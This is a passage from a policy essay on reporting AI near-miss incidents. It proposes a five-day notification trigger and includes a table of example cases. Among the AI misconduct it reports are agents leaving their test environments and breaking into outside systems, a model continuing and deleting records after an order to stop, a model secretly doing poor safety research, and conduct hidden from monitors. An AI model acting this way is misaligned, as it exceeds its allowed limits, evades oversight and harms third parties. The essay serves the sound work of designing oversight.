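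**Companies may stop looking for problems.** A developer that has to report every problem it finds might not look as hard. This seems the strongest objection, because none of the authorities has routine access to a company's logs. One remedy is to require developers to look for problems as well as report them. Arnold and Llerena want minimum standards for risk assessments, so that a company can't escape a duty by doing them badly, and OpenAI's own request includes a duty to monitor.

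Detecting an incident often takes longer than reporting it. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police during testing. Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police were informed in early October. Even a 24-hour reporting deadline would have saved only a few days, because most of the delay came before the company knew.

The other remedy is to make reporting less risky for the company. Hoefer observes that a candid report helps anyone trying to prevent the next incident but is just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what the company knew. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed safe harbours to protect companies from liability arising from their reports. It also suggested that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

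A safe harbour should prevent regulators from basing a fine on a prompt and complete report, but it should not excuse the underlying conduct, because a negligent developer could then gain immunity simply by reporting. Hugging Face, for example, could still sue over the break-in using its own evidence. GovAI's suggestion to start with pilots is sensible, because nobody knows how much protection companies need before they will be frank.

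**Leaks of sensitive detail.** A good incident report may explain how to defeat a model's safeguards, so a leak could lead to another incident. California already exempts reports from public records requests, and companies may redact what they call trade secrets even from the versions legislators see, according to CalMatters. The greater danger at present is that useful information doesn't reach the people who could act on it. An authority can warn other developers about a flaw without naming the company or publishing the prompt that exploited it.

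Apollo Research (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, compares defining a reportable incident to defining an attack for a company's cybersecurity team. A definition that is too narrow misses attacks, one that is too wide creates unnecessary work, and one that is too complicated gives the attacker more time. SB 53's deception category, with its five conditions, is too complicated.

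The number of reports looks manageable if only frontier developers have to file them. The Governor's announcement mentions dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. A small office could read dozens of reports a year, but not reports on every mistake by every agent in public use, so it's safer to widen the list of events before the list of companies. Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical fields, discuss combining mandatory reporting above set thresholds with voluntary channels. This would let an agency hear about smaller problems without requiring every company to report them.

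### An illustrative near-miss trigger

The following illustrative wording combines the idea of uninstructed action from the federal definitions with the five-day limit from the EU's Code, so that signatories could follow a single deadline.

> A frontier developer must notify the authority within five days of reasonably suspecting either of two events, at any stage from training to public use, even if nobody has been harmed. The first is that one of its models took an action that neither its operator nor an attacker had instructed, and in doing so (a) reached a person or computer system outside the limits of its task, (b) continued after an order to stop, or (c) hid its conduct from the people or software monitoring it. The second is that the model itself, or anyone else without permission, gained access to the unpublished weights of a frontier model. Conduct that the developer designed a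 test to produce is exempt if it stayed inside the test. The developer may instead report conduct under (c) in a quarterly list if it affected only the developer's own systems.

Clause 1 applies to any model a frontier developer runs or sells, including smaller ones, because one of the models that broke out during Anthropic's tests was below SB 53's threshold.

| Incident | Report due? | Reason |
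|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff see an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet, late May 2026 | Yes, by 5 June | It left the limits of its task |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes, by 25 July | OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents flood RubyGems with packages | Yes, five days after OpenAI suspected them | They reached an outside system |
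| Anthropic's model submits real visa applications | Yes | It had instructions to use a practice form |
| An insurer's agent deletes records after an order to stop | Yes | It kept going |
| An intruder copies model weights, discovered on 9 March | Yes, by 14 March | Access to weights is enough |
| A model secretly does poor safety research | Probably, in the quarterly list | It misled the staff overseeing it |
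| Outsiders use Anthropic's Mythos without permission | No | They didn't reach the weights |
| A competitor imitates a model through mass querying | No | The model answered questions as intended |
| A chatbot calls for the overthrow of the Communist Party | No | It answered a user within its task |
| A chatbot contributes to a user's suicide | No | Same reason, though the EU's existing duty applies |
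| A hospital's AI recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse notices | No | The advice was wrong, but the system stayed within its task |

The first row is the best argument for such a rule. Under it, an authority would have known about the earlier escape for more than a month before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face on 11 July. The authority might have done nothing, but it could at least have asked OpenAI whether its test environments were secure.

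The hospital case is a typical near miss, but the reporting trigger doesn't cover it. Covering bad advice as well would require reports from hospitals and other users, since the developer may never hear about the mistake. Those reports would need a separate duty, closer to the one Matias and Zhang propose.

The phrase "the limits of its task" is also a weak point. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a website, and the agent downloads a free software library the programmer never mentioned. Under a strict reading, this might be reportable. An exemption for ordinary use of public websites would remove thousands of such cases, but it could also exempt the agents on the German wiki, which anyone could edit. The federal definition excludes trivial cases by requiring "significant" actions, but that lets the developer decide what is significant. It would be better to let developers put minor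 cases in the quarterly list, where the authority can see which cases they treated as minor.

### What has become law

As of the end of November 2026, none of the three jurisdictions legally required developers to report near misses. Newsom's executive order required state agencies to produce recommendations, which appear in the November report. Neither document changes what developers must report to Cal OES, and doing so will require a bill.

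California enacted two related laws in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for these organisations. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. The two laws could eventually supply the investigators that GovAI wants.

New York's and Illinois's laws take effect at the beginning of 2027, and both set a 72-hour reporting deadline. They share SB 53's definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. The federal practices, OpenAI's framework and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement are voluntary.

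Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign or veto a bill widening California's reporting duty. A bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028, unless the legislature passed it as an urgent measure by a two-thirds vote.
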